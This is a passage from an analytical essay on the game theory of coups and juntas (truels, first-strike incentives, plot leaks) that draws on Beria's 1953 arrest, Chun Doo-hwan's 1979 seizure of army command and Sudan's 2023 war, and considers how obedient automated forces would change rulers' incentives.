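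Game theorists have studied the bystander's position through the truel, a duel among three people. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, Martin Shubik coined the word in 1964, and in 1975 Marc Kilgour began the game-theoretic analysis of truels in which the players fire in turn, each aiming at only one opponent at a time. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a column about an article by Kilgour and Steven Brams, contains a typical problem. Arnold hits his target 30% of the time, Bert always hits and Charlie hits half the time. They fire in that order, repeatedly, until one is left. The problem is to decide what Arnold should do with his first shot.

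- If he fires into the air, Bert shoots Charlie, who is the more dangerous of his opponents. Arnold then gets one shot at Bert before Bert kills him, so he survives 30% of the time.
- If he aims at Charlie and hits, Bert has nobody left to shoot but Arnold. If he misses, he is where he would have been after firing into the air. Overall, he survives 21% of the time.
- If he aims at Bert and hits, Charlie fires next, and Arnold survives the duel with Charlie about 23% of the time. If he misses, he again has a 30% chance. Overall, he survives about 28% of the time.

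Arnold should fire into the air. If he aims at Bert, he is better off missing, because killing Bert would give Charlie the next shot with Arnold as his only target.

The weakest player often does well in a truel, or three-way duel, because the stronger two shoot at each other while he stands aside. In one example where Charlie fires before Bert, Arnold, the weakest, survives 38% of the time, Bert 35% and Charlie 27%. In 1954, Shubik thought that a weak country might similarly benefit from a conflict between two strong ones. In a junta, the commander of a small palace guard might gain from a quarrel between the army chief and the interior minister, as long as both were too busy to attack him first.

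This advantage depends on the rules. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium (a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only his own) where the strongest player is the most likely to survive. The two stronger players hold their fire until the weakest shoots at one of them, which he has to do because everyone gets nothing if all three decline to fire in succession. Peace may be worth a great deal to everyone in a junta, in which case its weakest member is under no such pressure.

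Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assumed that all three players are perfect shots and that each wants first to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. In every version they studied, with the number of rounds fixed in advance, someone shoots. The 3-4-5 junta, by contrast, is peaceful, and the bystander explains much of the difference.

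Suppose that three players choose at the same moment in each round whether to shoot, and that they have agreed not to. If there is only one round, a player who breaks the agreement kills a rival and survives, because the third player never gets a turn to respond. If there are more rounds, he and the third player kill each other in the next one, so he would have done better to keep the agreement. But the agreement still fails if everyone knows which round is the last, because the players will shoot in that round and so have less to gain by waiting. *Truel in the Sun* reports that Kilgour and Brams found that an indefinite number of rounds can deter players, because nobody can plan to get in the last shot.

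Bossert and colleagues also considered players who can make enforceable agreements. When these players choose simultaneously whether to fire, everyone holding fire is a stable outcome. Joint authorisation could help enforce such agreements.

### Reaching both rivals at once

If one shot can hit both opponents in a truel (a three-person duel), a shooter who never misses can kill them both by firing first. Unlike in an ordinary truel, no bystander is left to fire back, so the first attack ends the contest even if a hundred rounds remain.

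An attacker may not need fast weapons to defeat both rivals before either can respond. A general could arrest both colleagues at the same meeting with only a few armed men and a locked door, or send soldiers to both their homes at the same hour of the night. By contrast, suppose the army chief's drones can kill the interior minister in ten seconds but can't turn to the guard commander until they have finished. If the guard commander's machines react within one second, they have plenty of time to attack.

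Speed is therefore an advantage only if it leaves the bystander too little time to respond. It is most useful when the attacker's forces are automated and the bystander's are not. If the guard commander has to wake up, work out what has happened and telephone his officers, two strikes ten minutes apart may be as good as simultaneous ones. If both sides have machines that react in seconds, faster weapons help the bystander as much as the attacker. Being able to strike both rivals at once still helps the attacker, because the bystander's fast machines are no use if the first attack has already destroyed them or killed the only person they obey.

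Killing two rivals is harder than killing one. An attack that has a 90% chance of killing each of them, independently, has only an 81% chance of killing both. At 98% each, the chance of killing both is 96%. If the attack relies on one flaw in software that both rivals use, it might succeed against both or fail against both, which would remove most of the protection that a second rival provides. The drone attacks of June 2025 give some evidence on whether real strikes reach all their targets.

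The rulers can make simultaneous attacks harder by never meeting in one place and by using different software suppliers. They could also agree that if one of them attacks another, the third ruler's machines will immediately attack the aggressor. If no outsider was responsible, the third ruler knows whom to suspect, because only one other member is left. But if a member dies in an accident, a machine with that standing order might respond as if it were an attack and start a war.

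### Why a pair may race to shoot

An attacker who kills only one of his two colleagues is left in a junta of two. *The Instability of Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) gives a bleak account of what might happen next. In its model, two partners have agreed on how to divide their assets, and each has some chance of eliminating the other by shooting. If a shooter succeeds, he takes everything. If he fails, the other shoots back, and if both survive, the old agreement continues.

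Suppose two partners share equally, and one succeeds 80% of the time when he shoots and the other 40%. The poor shot would prefer peace, which gives him 0.5, to shooting first, which gives him an expected share of 0.46. But the good shot can expect 0.86 by shooting first, so he will want to attack. The poor shot knows this, and because he can expect only 0.14 if he waits, he tries to shoot first as well. Brams and Kilgour proved that, whatever the division and whatever the two chances of success, at least one partner always wants to shoot, and the other then wants to shoot before he does.

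This race happens even between exact equals, who were safe from each other in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because neither could win. In the duel, each has some chance of winning, and the only risk in a failed attack is being hit in return. When Brams and Kilgour assumed that shooting also destroys part of the assets, both partners held their fire if neither was likely to succeed. If one had a high chance of success, both still shot. Reliable automated weapons would give the members of a junta that high chance, so they would shoot unless the damage were very great.

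### What the models leave out

The 3-4-5 example assumes that all three rulers know exactly how strong the others are. The minister refuses to help the army chief remove the guard commander because she knows she would then lose a fight with the army chief. In practice, nobody has seen such robots fight each other, so the rulers could misjudge their strength. If the minister and the army chief each believe they would win the fight between them, they may agree to remove the guard commander, each planning to betray the other. Uncertainty can also restrain a ruler, because if he doesn't know whether striking first would multiply his strength by 1.2 or by 2, he may not want to risk his life to find out.

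A partner who refuses to join a plot can also reveal it. In the model, the army chief can suggest removing the guard commander, hear the minister say no and suffer no consequences. In a real junta, even asking is risky, because the minister might tell the guard commander, and they would then have new evidence that the army chief was dangerous. A ruler whose machines can strike both colleagues at once doesn't have to ask anyone, so the others lose the warning as well as the power to block the plot by refusing.

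The rulers' power also depends on people outside the group. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on such regimes, lists palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's supporting coalition among the dangers from within, and mass protests and revolutions among those from outside. A junta member might therefore spare a weak colleague who has the loyalty of a region or the trust of the central bank. The model treats each ruler's power as a fixed number that disappears when the ruler is eliminated, but a dead general's officers might fight on or join whoever looks likely to win.

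Robots that obey whoever holds the keys would be easier to share out than officers. Suppose the army chief and the minister remove the guard commander and split his 3 units, with the minister taking 2 and the army chief 1. Each now has 6, so neither has a majority, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model they are safe from each other. The minister would no longer need the guard commander alive. She would still have to worry about the handover, because if the army chief took all the keys first, he would have 8 units to her 4.

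Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every member prefers a smaller group as long as he is in it. But a ruler may want to keep a colleague who runs a ministry well, or may be content with his own share. Even a contented ruler could still attack out of fear.

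## The arrest of Beria in Moscow, June 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and a ten-man committee called the Presidium took over the Soviet Union. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrentiy Beria became one of his deputies and minister of internal affairs, which gave him command of the security police and of the guards who protected his colleagues. Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's Central Committee and, on paper, held one of the weakest positions of the ten. Yet sixteen weeks after Stalin's death, Khrushchev and a few others arrested Beria, and in December they had him shot.

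Joseph Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, finds little sign that Beria and his colleagues quarrelled over policy. Beria reopened cases against people whom Stalin's police had framed, forbade torture and wanted more non-Russians in senior posts, and his colleagues mostly agreed with him. They feared his police and the compromising papers and recordings that he might hold on each of them. He tried hard to be friendly. He had Molotov's wife released from prison, and if Khrushchev didn't telephone for a day, Beria rang to ask why. Khrushchev told the Central Committee that this affection had made him suspicious. Beria's charm didn't reassure anyone, because a colleague planning a coup would have had the same reasons to be friendly.

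### Recruiting the plotters and the officers

Most of what we know about how the plotters against Beria were recruited comes from Khrushchev, who put himself at the centre of it. *Utrensningen av Berija enligt Chrusjtjov*, a Swedish text of his memoir, describes him taking Malenkov aside at Stalin's deathbed and getting a cold reply. He tried again after Beria proposed building seaside villas for the leaders in the middle of Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Khrushchev told Malenkov that this was a trap, because families would be driven from their homes and the public would blame Malenkov. Malenkov began to wonder. In the extracts in Time's *Khrushchev*, Khrushchev later told Malenkov that Beria was "sharpening his knives" and that the time had come to resist. Edward Crankshaw, who introduced the memoir, doubted that everything happened just as Khrushchev described, and suspected that some of the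 marshals had been active much earlier.

Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, was already Khrushchev's ally. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, wanted to go further than Khrushchev, who had suggested only dismissing Beria. Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, opened the conversation by praising Beria loudly, so Khrushchev told him nothing. Lazar Kaganovich asked who else was in favour. Khrushchev named Malenkov, Bulganin, Molotov and Maksim Saburov. Together with Khrushchev they made a majority of the leaders other than Beria, and Kaganovich agreed. As Torigian points out, Khrushchev could have won Kaganovich over by misreporting what the others thought. Kaganovich later denied asking about a majority and said he had proposed only to weaken Beria. Khrushchev was still trying to enlist Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, on the morning of the arrest.

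Nobody is sure who first proposed arresting Beria, or when. The plot lasted at most the sixteen weeks between Stalin's death and the arrest, and its most dangerous part was probably shorter. To win over Mikoyan, Khrushchev cited a threat that Beria had made against Bulganin after an argument about East Germany. Many memoirs date the argument to 27 May. If they are right, the threat was at most a month old when Khrushchev cited it.

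The plotters had no armed men. Khrushchev feared that if they even raised the question of dismissing Beria, he would order the guards in the next room to arrest them all. General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded Moscow's air defences, agreed to help. Malenkov later admitted to him that one marshal had refused. Ten more generals and marshals joined Moskalenko, including Georgy Zhukov, the celebrated wartime commander, who believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. Officers normally had to hand in their weapons at the Kremlin, so Bulganin arranged for this group to keep theirs. Pavel Artemyev, the commander of the Moscow military region, came from the security police and supported Beria. Zhukov suggested a large exercise in Kalinin that Artemyev would have to attend, and Moskalenko took over his post.

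Moskalenko thought that only four members of the Presidium (Khrushchev, Malenkov, Bulganin and Molotov) expected an arrest. Adding the eleven officers, the marshal who refused, and members such as Kaganovich and Mikoyan who knew at least part of the plan brings the total to about twenty people, not counting aides and drivers. CIA analysts afterwards thought it "almost impossible" that anyone could have arranged the arrest while Beria was in Moscow, given his informers and police.

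### The meeting and the night that followed

In the version Time published, the Presidium met on 26 June with the officers waiting in a separate room. Khrushchev asked for the floor and denounced Beria. Beria, who was sitting next to him, asked what was going on. Khrushchev recalled that Malenkov panicked and pressed a secret button without putting the motion to a vote. The officers came in and Zhukov told Beria to put his hands up. Khrushchev thought Beria had a weapon in his briefcase and seized his arm, but Beria was unarmed.

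Khrushchev told an adviser a different story, that he himself had given the order to Moskalenko. According to Malenkov's former assistant, Dmitrii Sukhanov, Khrushchev and Bulganin had been conspiring with Beria, and Malenkov spared their lives on condition that Bulganin smuggle the officers into the Kremlin in his car. Historians have found no official transcript of the meeting. In the rough draft of his speech, Malenkov proposed only to remove Beria as deputy premier and put him in charge of the oil industry, and Mikoyan said he had agreed to nothing more. When the officers burst in, several members jumped out of their seats, and Zhukov had the impression that some of them suspected him of staging a military coup. The Soviet leaders made their charges against Beria public in 1953, but no public account of how they had arrested him appeared in the Soviet Union until February 1988, when a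 weekly printed Khrushchev's version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*.

Holding Beria was harder than seizing him, because his own men still guarded the building. Moskalenko and four other officers kept him in the premier's lounge, where he tried to signal to the guards. Around midnight thirty armed officers arrived to relieve them, and the group drove Beria out in a military vehicle. Torigian writes that they took him to a Moscow garrison, while History Today's *Lavrenti Beria Executed* names Lefortovo prison; both say he ended up in an underground bunker. Moskalenko stationed the Kantemir and Taman tank divisions in the capital. Naval frontier guards took over the Kremlin, the army surrounded the ministry's buildings, and the plotters replaced the leaders' bodyguards. The security police did not try to rescue Beria. Torigian thinks this was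 mainly because they did not want to fight a civil war against an army that already had him.

### Whether Beria was planning a coup

Khrushchev told Malenkov that special divisions were coming to Moscow "for some reason", hinting that Beria might use them. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. After the arrest the Central Committee met to condemn him, but the Wilson Center describes the transcripts of its meetings in these years as theatrical, with Presidium members both staging the drama and playing the leading parts. In a telegram of 18 July, Britain's Commonwealth Relations Office (1953) concluded that most of the charges were either unreal or could be read either way, but that the charge that he had used the security police against the party leadership might well be true. In *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, written in custody, Beria (1953) addressed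 the premier as "Dear Georgii!" and took all the blame for his behaviour towards him. He later admitted in court to seeking popularity and meddling in other people's work, but denied trying to seize power.

Years later, Molotov called the story of a coup "foolishness", but said that they had believed it, had no time to find out and could not take the risk. They might have been killed if they had waited, so a modest suspicion was enough to make them act. In Schelling's terms, their critical probability was low. A committee that distrusts a colleague can normally vote to move him to a smaller job and see how he reacts. But these men expected Beria to treat such a vote as an attack and respond with arrests, so even those who might have been content with a demotion had to prepare to use force.

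The plotters' motives were also partly preventive. Beria ran the atomic programme, and Bulganin complained that Beria was collecting military information without the defence minister's knowledge. Torigian thinks that signs of Beria's growing hold over the military probably persuaded the plotters that they could wait no longer.

### How recruitment exposes a plot

Each person whom plotters approach may warn the victim. Suppose that each one keeps silent with probability 1 − *r*, independently of the others. A plot that approaches *k* people then stays secret with probability

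(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If *r* is 5%, the plot stays secret 60% of the time with ten people, 46% with the fifteen of 1953, and 13% with forty. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody knows what *r* was in Moscow or would be elsewhere. *k* counts everyone the plotters approach, including those who refuse, because the marshal who refused in 1953 could have gone straight to Beria.

In real plots, leaks are not independent. Plotters start with the people they trust most, so the tenth recruit is usually riskier than the first. People also influence each other. By Khrushchev's account, Kaganovich agreed once he heard that a majority had, but when a plot looks doomed, everyone in it has a reason to confess first. One microphone can also expose a whole group. Malenkov and Khrushchev would not talk at Malenkov's home because they feared Beria was listening, though they later said he had not been.

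Suppose that half the time everybody in a plot is reliable, and half the time morale is bad and each person has a 10% chance of talking. The average risk per person is still 5%, but a plot of forty stays secret about 51% of the time, instead of the 13% given by the simple formula. The formula can therefore underestimate the chance that a large conspiracy stays secret.

The formula also leaves out time. If each person has a 0.2% chance of talking on any given day, fifteen people who all know for thirty days have a 41% chance of keeping the secret. If four of them know for thirty days and the eleven officers know for only one, the chance is 77%. Plotters can improve their odds of keeping the secret by recruiting late, but then they have less time to find out whether the recruits will help.

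The same leaders ran into this problem in June 1957, when Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich tried to remove Khrushchev. Malenkov had by then lost the premiership, much as the weaker partner loses out in the three-ruler model, though he was not killed. Abramova (2013), in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, explains that they wanted the support of Zhukov, now defence minister, but waited until the day of the first meeting to find out where he stood. He backed Khrushchev. Abramova concludes that Zhukov had also been telling Khrushchev about his earlier conversations with them, although this rests largely on Khrushchev's own explanation of why Zhukov had been seeing them.

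A warning also has to arrive in time. In Sukhanov's version of the 1953 arrest, Khrushchev and Bulganin left a piece of paper with the word "alarm" on it in Beria's office, but he went to the meeting without stopping there.

Needing helpers also discourages plotting. Take the earlier example, in which ruling alone is worth 100, sharing power 99 and dying 0, and suppose that a strike works 90% of the time if it stays secret. If neither ruler needs helpers, the critical probability is about 18%. If each has to approach ten people, with *r* at 5%, a plot succeeds only 54% of the time and the critical probability rises to 92%. If each has to approach forty, a ruler does better to wait even when she is sure that her colleague is plotting, because his plot will probably leak. Automated forces may still need a few technicians, and having to approach just two people doubles the critical probability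 to 36%.

### If the plotters had commanded machines

With obedient machines, Khrushchev and his allies could have skipped most of what they did to arrest Beria, including sounding out marshals, getting guns past the Kremlin's weapons check, sending Artemyev to an exercise and finding thirty officers to relieve the guards at midnight.

Even with drones, the plotters would still have needed to reach Beria. The meeting made that much easier because it put him at a known table at a known hour, away from his guards. An attacker with drones also needs to know where his target will be and when, and a ruler who fears drones can sleep in different houses and join meetings by video. The attacker also has to place the drones within range without anyone noticing, which took many months in at least one of the drone attacks of June 2025. If he has partners, they all have to act on the same day.

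Robot guards would have made the hours after the arrest much harder for the plotters. In 1953 Beria was held until midnight in a building full of his own men, who did nothing because they did not know he had been arrested. Robots that expected a signal from him every minute would have raised the alarm almost at once, unless the plotters could fake the signal. Thirty officers could not have relieved the robots just by turning up. They would have needed the codes that the robots obeyed, or enough force to destroy them. Human policemen could also have decided that Beria's cause was lost, as soldiers caught between two sides often do, but robots would have gone on following their last instructions. If the robots obeyed only Beria, the plotters would have been safer killing him than holding him in a lounge where he might still get a message out.

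Beria had less to gain from obedient machines than his rivals did, because he already had guards who were nearly as obedient. By the plotters' own account, his guards would have arrested the whole Presidium if he had told them to, while his rivals had to put a force together from nothing. Such machines would also have made his informers and listening devices much less useful, because these catch people who talk to each other, and a colleague who could strike alone would not need to talk.

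This comparison assumes that Beria's rivals would have had machines of their own, but Khrushchev had no ministry and no troops. He could only persuade people. If the army had consisted of machines that answered only to the defence minister, Khrushchev would have needed to win over Bulganin, and if Bulganin had refused, he could not have turned to an officer like Moskalenko instead. If the machines had belonged to the security police, Beria would have had a force certain to fight for him, which he lacked on the night of 26 June. Abramova argues that only the army could have been a real counterweight to his police. It could do so because it was a separate force with officers who were willing to act against him.

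## The seizure of army command in Seoul, December 1979

In South Korea in 1979, the head of the army reportedly planned to demote a dangerous subordinate, who arrested him. Beria's colleagues had thought Beria would do the same to them if they demoted him, so they arrested him first.

On 26 October the head of the Korean intelligence service shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. Prime Minister Choi Kyu-hah became acting president, and within hours the government declared martial law everywhere except the island of Jeju. According to *Gwangju Uprising*, the government put General Jeong Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, in charge of martial law. Jeong told Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the military's Defence Security Command, to take custody of the assassin and investigate the murder. Jeong commanded the troops, but Chun controlled the intelligence agency that watched them and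 could question anyone connected with the murder. That could include Jeong, who had been nearby when Park died. Chun also led Hanahoe, a secret society of army officers formed in 1963.

Chun was formally Jeong's subordinate, so the two were less equal than the members of the juntas in the models. But President Choi had no troops of his own, and neither general could safely ignore the other.

### The plan to transfer Chun

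Breen (2010), in *Century General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup*, writes that Chun's group rebelled when it learned of a plan to move him to a field command. He would have lost the agency, the investigation and most of his influence in the capital. If that was his reason, the attack was preventive rather than preemptive.

The dates leave some doubt about whether rumours of Chun's dismissal prompted the arrest of Jeong. The fullest account of the coup is *12/12*, a book by a newspaper reporter who interviewed more than 100 people involved and plainly sympathises with the losers. It dates the final decision to arrest Jeong to about 5 December, but discusses the rumours together with a golf meeting on 9 December. If the rumours began at that meeting, Chun's group had already decided on the arrest. Chun may still have felt his position weakening before anyone mentioned a transfer, because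 Jeong had given command of the capital's garrison to Major General Jang Tae-wan in November, an appointment that caused a backlash.

William Gleysteen, the American ambassador, saw ambition rather than fear as the motive. *28 years on, Cherokee Files still making news in Korea* (Shorrock, 2024) quotes a cable in which he described "a carefully planned takeover of the military power positions". The two explanations are compatible, because an ambitious man who expects to lose his post has good reason to plan carefully.

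### The arrest

Chun thought he had too few investigators to arrest the army chief on their own, so he invited friendly commanders to meet on the evening of 12 December at the headquarters of the 30th Security Group, a garrison unit in Gyeongbokgung Palace. The code name was "Birthday party", and *12/12* reports that everyone came. Chun had also arranged for the three generals best placed to stop him, the commanders of the special forces, the capital garrison and the military police, to be at dinner across the city.

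The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the winners' version in *Cable, South Korean Minister of Foreign Affairs to All Overseas Mission Chiefs* (1979), sent at 11 the next morning. It told embassies that an investigator had gone to Jeong's residence at 7 p.m. to check a new fact about the assassination, and that "a minor collision" with a guard had followed. The reporter's interviews describe rifle fire at exactly 7.20 and two black cars speeding out of the gate about seven minutes later with Jeong inside.

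The three generals were at dinner when they heard of the shooting at about 7.35, and they left for their headquarters. Chun had taken Jeong prisoner but had not won control of the army.

### Ten hours of recruiting

Both sides spent the night trying to find troops. Army headquarters declared an emergency and gathered its staff in an underground bunker. Jang, the garrison commander, wanted to attack the palace where Chun's allies were meeting, though some of the troops guarding it belonged to his own command. The defence minister, who could have given both sides a lawful order, took his family to an American base and was missing for about two hours.

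Chun wanted President Choi to approve the arrest. Choi held out, so several generals went together to demand his signature, and Chun's men cut off the residence from the outside. With Choi's signature, Chun could show undecided officers that resisting him meant disobeying the president.

The units that mattered most did not behave as the army's chain of command would have predicted:

| Unit | Its formal superior | What it did |
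|---|---|---|
| 30th Security Group | Jang, the garrison commander | Hosted Chun's meeting |
| 1st Airborne Brigade | The special forces commander | Entered Seoul for Chun and took army headquarters and the defence ministry |
| 3rd Airborne Brigade | The special forces commander | Arrested the special forces commander |
| 9th Airborne Brigade | The special forces commander | Set out to help army headquarters, then turned back |
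| A regiment of the 9th Division | The Third Army | Entered Seoul for Chun |
| The garrison's military police | Jang, the garrison commander | Arrested the generals resisting Chun |

Chun's personal ties explain several of these rows. Kirk notes in *Chun vs Chung* that the 9th Division's commander, Roh Tae-woo, had been Chun's classmate at the military academy. The commander of the 1st Airborne belonged to Hanahoe. Chun also had help from above his rank. An American document quoted in *Classified documents reveal Washington’s shifting perception of Chun’s 1979 mutiny* (2024) names Lieutenant General Hwang Young-si, a corps commander, as a leader of the group.

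The defenders' best chance was the 9th Airborne Brigade, the only brigade that moved on the orders of army headquarters. *12/12* attributes its retreat to the Defence Security Command's control of military communications, which let Chun's side block troop movements. The book also describes a gentlemen's agreement between the two sides that did not hold. Jang could not make up for the lost brigade. In *The 12.12 Coup and Me*, he recalls that artillery failed to enter Seoul and comrades changed sides. Some of his own people also opposed sending out the troops he still had.

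The army's leaders made their position worse by abandoning the headquarters bunker and moving to Jang's command post, so the 1st Airborne captured an almost empty headquarters. Towards dawn, Jang's own military police arrested the generals at the command post, which ended organised resistance. Choi approved Jeong's arrest about ten hours after it happened. The defenders therefore had most of a night to find troops but kept hardly any.

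In *The Situation in the Republic of Korea*, a memorandum to President Carter, his secretaries of state and defence, Vance and Brown (1979), thought the greatest danger was that the chain of command would unravel further, with more "moves or countermoves" by parts of the army. Some Korean officers were in fact considering a second coup to remove Chun. Kim (2021) reported in *The U.S. Knew, But Opposed a Counter Coup d'etat to Oust Chun Doo-hwan* that the United States detected this and opposed it.

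### Why officers join the side they expect to win

An officer asked to take sides during a coup may prefer one side, but he also knows that the losers may go to prison or worse. If he expects most other officers to back the coup, he is safer backing it too, and the others are making the same guess about him. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each player wants to do what the others do, so more than one outcome can be stable.

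The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup plotter wins by persuading officers that he has already won, even if few of them support him and he has few troops. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A plotter who seizes the radio station and calmly announces that the army supports him may gain its support as a result. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects two older views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side and that it is a kind of armed election won by the more popular side.

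A public announcement works better than many private calls because each officer who hears it also knows that the other officers have heard it, and that they know he has. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

Singh's evidence consists of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about 300 hours of interviews with participants, and detailed studies of several coups in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. He finds that successful plotters tended to be able to project control and make victory look inevitable, and that higher-ranking plotters succeeded more often. The correlations alone cannot show whether appearing in control helps a coup succeed, because a plotter who really controls the army will also look as though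 he does. The case studies are more useful because they show what officers believed when they chose a side, although people who backed a winner may misremember how sure they were.

The events in Seoul support part of this account. The airborne troops gained little military advantage by capturing an empty headquarters, but the capture made Chun look like the winner. The president's signature and the cable about a "minor collision", which presented the affair as over, had the same effect. The military police who arrested their own superiors seem to have joined a side that was already winning. Roh and the airborne commanders are harder to fit in, because they belonged to Chun's circle and acted for him before the outcome was clear. Their moves gave officers with no loyalty to Chun good reason to think he would win. Without such a circle, he would have had to bluff from the beginning.

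### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950, using data compiled by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) report in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* that attempts have become rarer, but the share that succeeds has stayed comparatively stable.

It is tempting to read this as meaning that a coup is a coin toss. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the figure reveals more about plotters than about the regimes they attack. Plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. Suppose that success would gain a plotter *G* and failure would cost him *L*. He acts once his chance of success, *p*, satisfies

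*p* × *G* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A plotter with as much to lose as to gain acts when his chance of success reaches 50%. If he would lose twice as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, he waits for 67%. A regime that becomes easier to overthrow would therefore face more attempts, but the success rate might hardly change. Automated forces could thus make coups easier even if the success rate stayed near one half. The rate would rise if a new weapon suddenly raised a plotter's chance from, say, 30% to 95%, because he would never have had the opportunity to act at 50%.

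Capozza also finds that plotters with the least firepower succeed most often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coups are battles. In his model, a plotter's weight depends on arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so a large crowd adds nothing to it.

Baker and colleagues built a model that they could fit to data on real coups. Each potential participant, who could be an officer, decides whether to join. The coup succeeds if the share who join is at least θ (theta), which measures the strength of the regime. Participants gain *b* if it succeeds and lose *k* if it fails. Those who stay out get nothing either way. If θ is between 0 and 1, everyone may join because they expect others to, or nobody may. Baker and colleagues resolve this with what theorists call a global game, in which each person has slightly different and imperfect information about how strong the regime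 is. There is then a single threshold of strength, below which the coup succeeds. When the information is very precise, the threshold can be worked out in three steps:

1. An officer who can't decide must think that success has a probability *P* for which *P* × *b* = (1 − *P*) × *k*. This gives *P* = *k* / (*b* + *k*).
2. He doesn't know whether the others are more or less optimistic than he is, so to him every share of joiners from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the threshold is θ\*, the chance that enough people join is 1 − θ\*.
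3. Setting the two equal gives θ\* = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

Suppose an officer would gain 1 from joining a successful coup and lose 3 from joining a failed one. The threshold is then 1/4, so a coup that needs more than a quarter of the officers will fail.

Officers who stay out of a coup are rarely safe, however. Capozza argues that the winners purge the losers, so officers who might have waited rush to choose a side. To illustrate, if an officer who stays out of a successful coup suffers a loss *d*, the threshold becomes (*b* + *d*) / (*b* + *d* + *k*). If *d* is 2, the threshold rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the coup can overthrow a regime twice as strong. Officers in Seoul also suffered for not joining. In January 1980 the winners reorganised the army, and generals who had criticised the mutiny lost their posts. Capozza adds that a vindictive reputation helps plotters only up to a point, because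 officers do not want to join a junta that may later purge them.

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, finds a positive and significant relationship between capturing the leader and success, and suggests that leaders with a separate presidential guard are less likely to be captured. Capture may go with success partly because plotters who were going to win anyway find it easier to reach the leader. Jeong's arrest took seven minutes, but Chun still needed a night to bring the army over to his side.

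### If the units had been machines

Suppose that robots had replaced the brigades in Seoul, and that each robot obeyed whoever held its codes. The defenders would have lost much of their ten hours. Jang's telephone appeals to soldiers' oaths would not have worked on robots, and he could not have found an undecided brigade, because every unit would already have been under someone's control. If Chun's first strike had also killed the three generals or taken their codes, nobody would have been able to resist by 7.30, or to plan a counter-coup with the army's remaining units a few weeks later.

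Losing this time to respond raises the incentive to strike first. An attacker has less to fear from the victim's allies, and a ruler who waits can no longer count on surviving the first attack and gathering support. Even the hours that the Seoul generals wasted would have done something to deter Chun beforehand, since he could not have known that they would waste them.

The attacker would also lose the ability to win by bluff, because a captured headquarters or a confident broadcast would have no effect on machines that operate regardless of who is winning. The 1st Airborne, the 3rd Airborne and the garrison's military police all acted against their formal superiors, which they could not have done if those superiors had held the codes. Chun would then have had only his investigators and whatever forces Roh commanded, probably too few to hold the capital.

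When rulers can no longer bluff, they have less incentive to strike, especially those with few forces of their own. But a half-successful attack becomes more dangerous, because the victim's robots won't surrender when the cause looks hopeless. The result may be a long war, like the one between Sudan's generals that began in 2023.

The earlier example, in which ruling alone is worth 100, sharing power 99 and dying 0, roughly shows how the two effects combine. The chances below are invented. In the last row, the stronger ruler is also assumed to win 85% of the time if both strike at once.

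| | Chance that a first strike succeeds (stronger ruler / weaker ruler) | Critical probability (stronger / weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Human units, which either ruler may win over | 60% / 60% | 80% / 80% |
| Machines, when surprise decides | 90% / 90% | 18% / 18% |
| Machines, when the size of each force decides | 90% / 20% | 64% / 94% |

If surprise decides the outcome, the loss of rallying time matters more. If size matters more than surprise, the weaker ruler has almost no reason to strike. The stronger ruler then has less to fear from her and, in this example, is less ready to attack than in the second row, though still more ready than a ruler with human units.

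Bluffing could still work against robots. Chun's advantage was his agency's control of the army's communications, and someone in the same position could send robots a forged order to stand down. Although a robot can't be persuaded to switch sides, it can accept a forged order as genuine, and a forgery that works on one robot may work on thousands.

Even if the force is automated, people outside it can wait to see who wins. Choi had no soldiers, but he held out for most of the night, and Chun went to great trouble to get his signature. Central bankers, ministers and foreign governments would face a similar choice after an automated seizure of power. Their refusal would hinder the attacker less if she no longer needed officers who cared whether the president had signed.

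## The war between Sudan's two ruling generals, April 2023

Chun took over South Korea's army in one night because units that formally belonged to his opponents fought for him. In Sudan, neither of the two ruling generals could win over the other's forces. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of state, commanded the regular army. His deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force of about 100,000. The two forces started fighting on 15 April 2023 and had not stopped by November 2026.

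### How Sudan came to have two armies

The RSF grew partly out of Omar al-Bashir's fear of a coup. Bashir, who ruled Sudan for thirty years, formed it in 2013, largely from militias that had fought rebels for him in the western region of Darfur. According to Rift Valley Institute's *Hemedti Challenges SAF's Control over Sudan* (2023), he took direct control of it in 2017 to balance the army and the intelligence service. Crisis Group's *Stopping Sudan's Descent into Full-Blown Civil War* (2023) adds that he wanted competing forces so that none of them could remove him. But in April 2019, during mass protests, the army and the RSF removed him together, much as two members of a three-person junta can remove the third.

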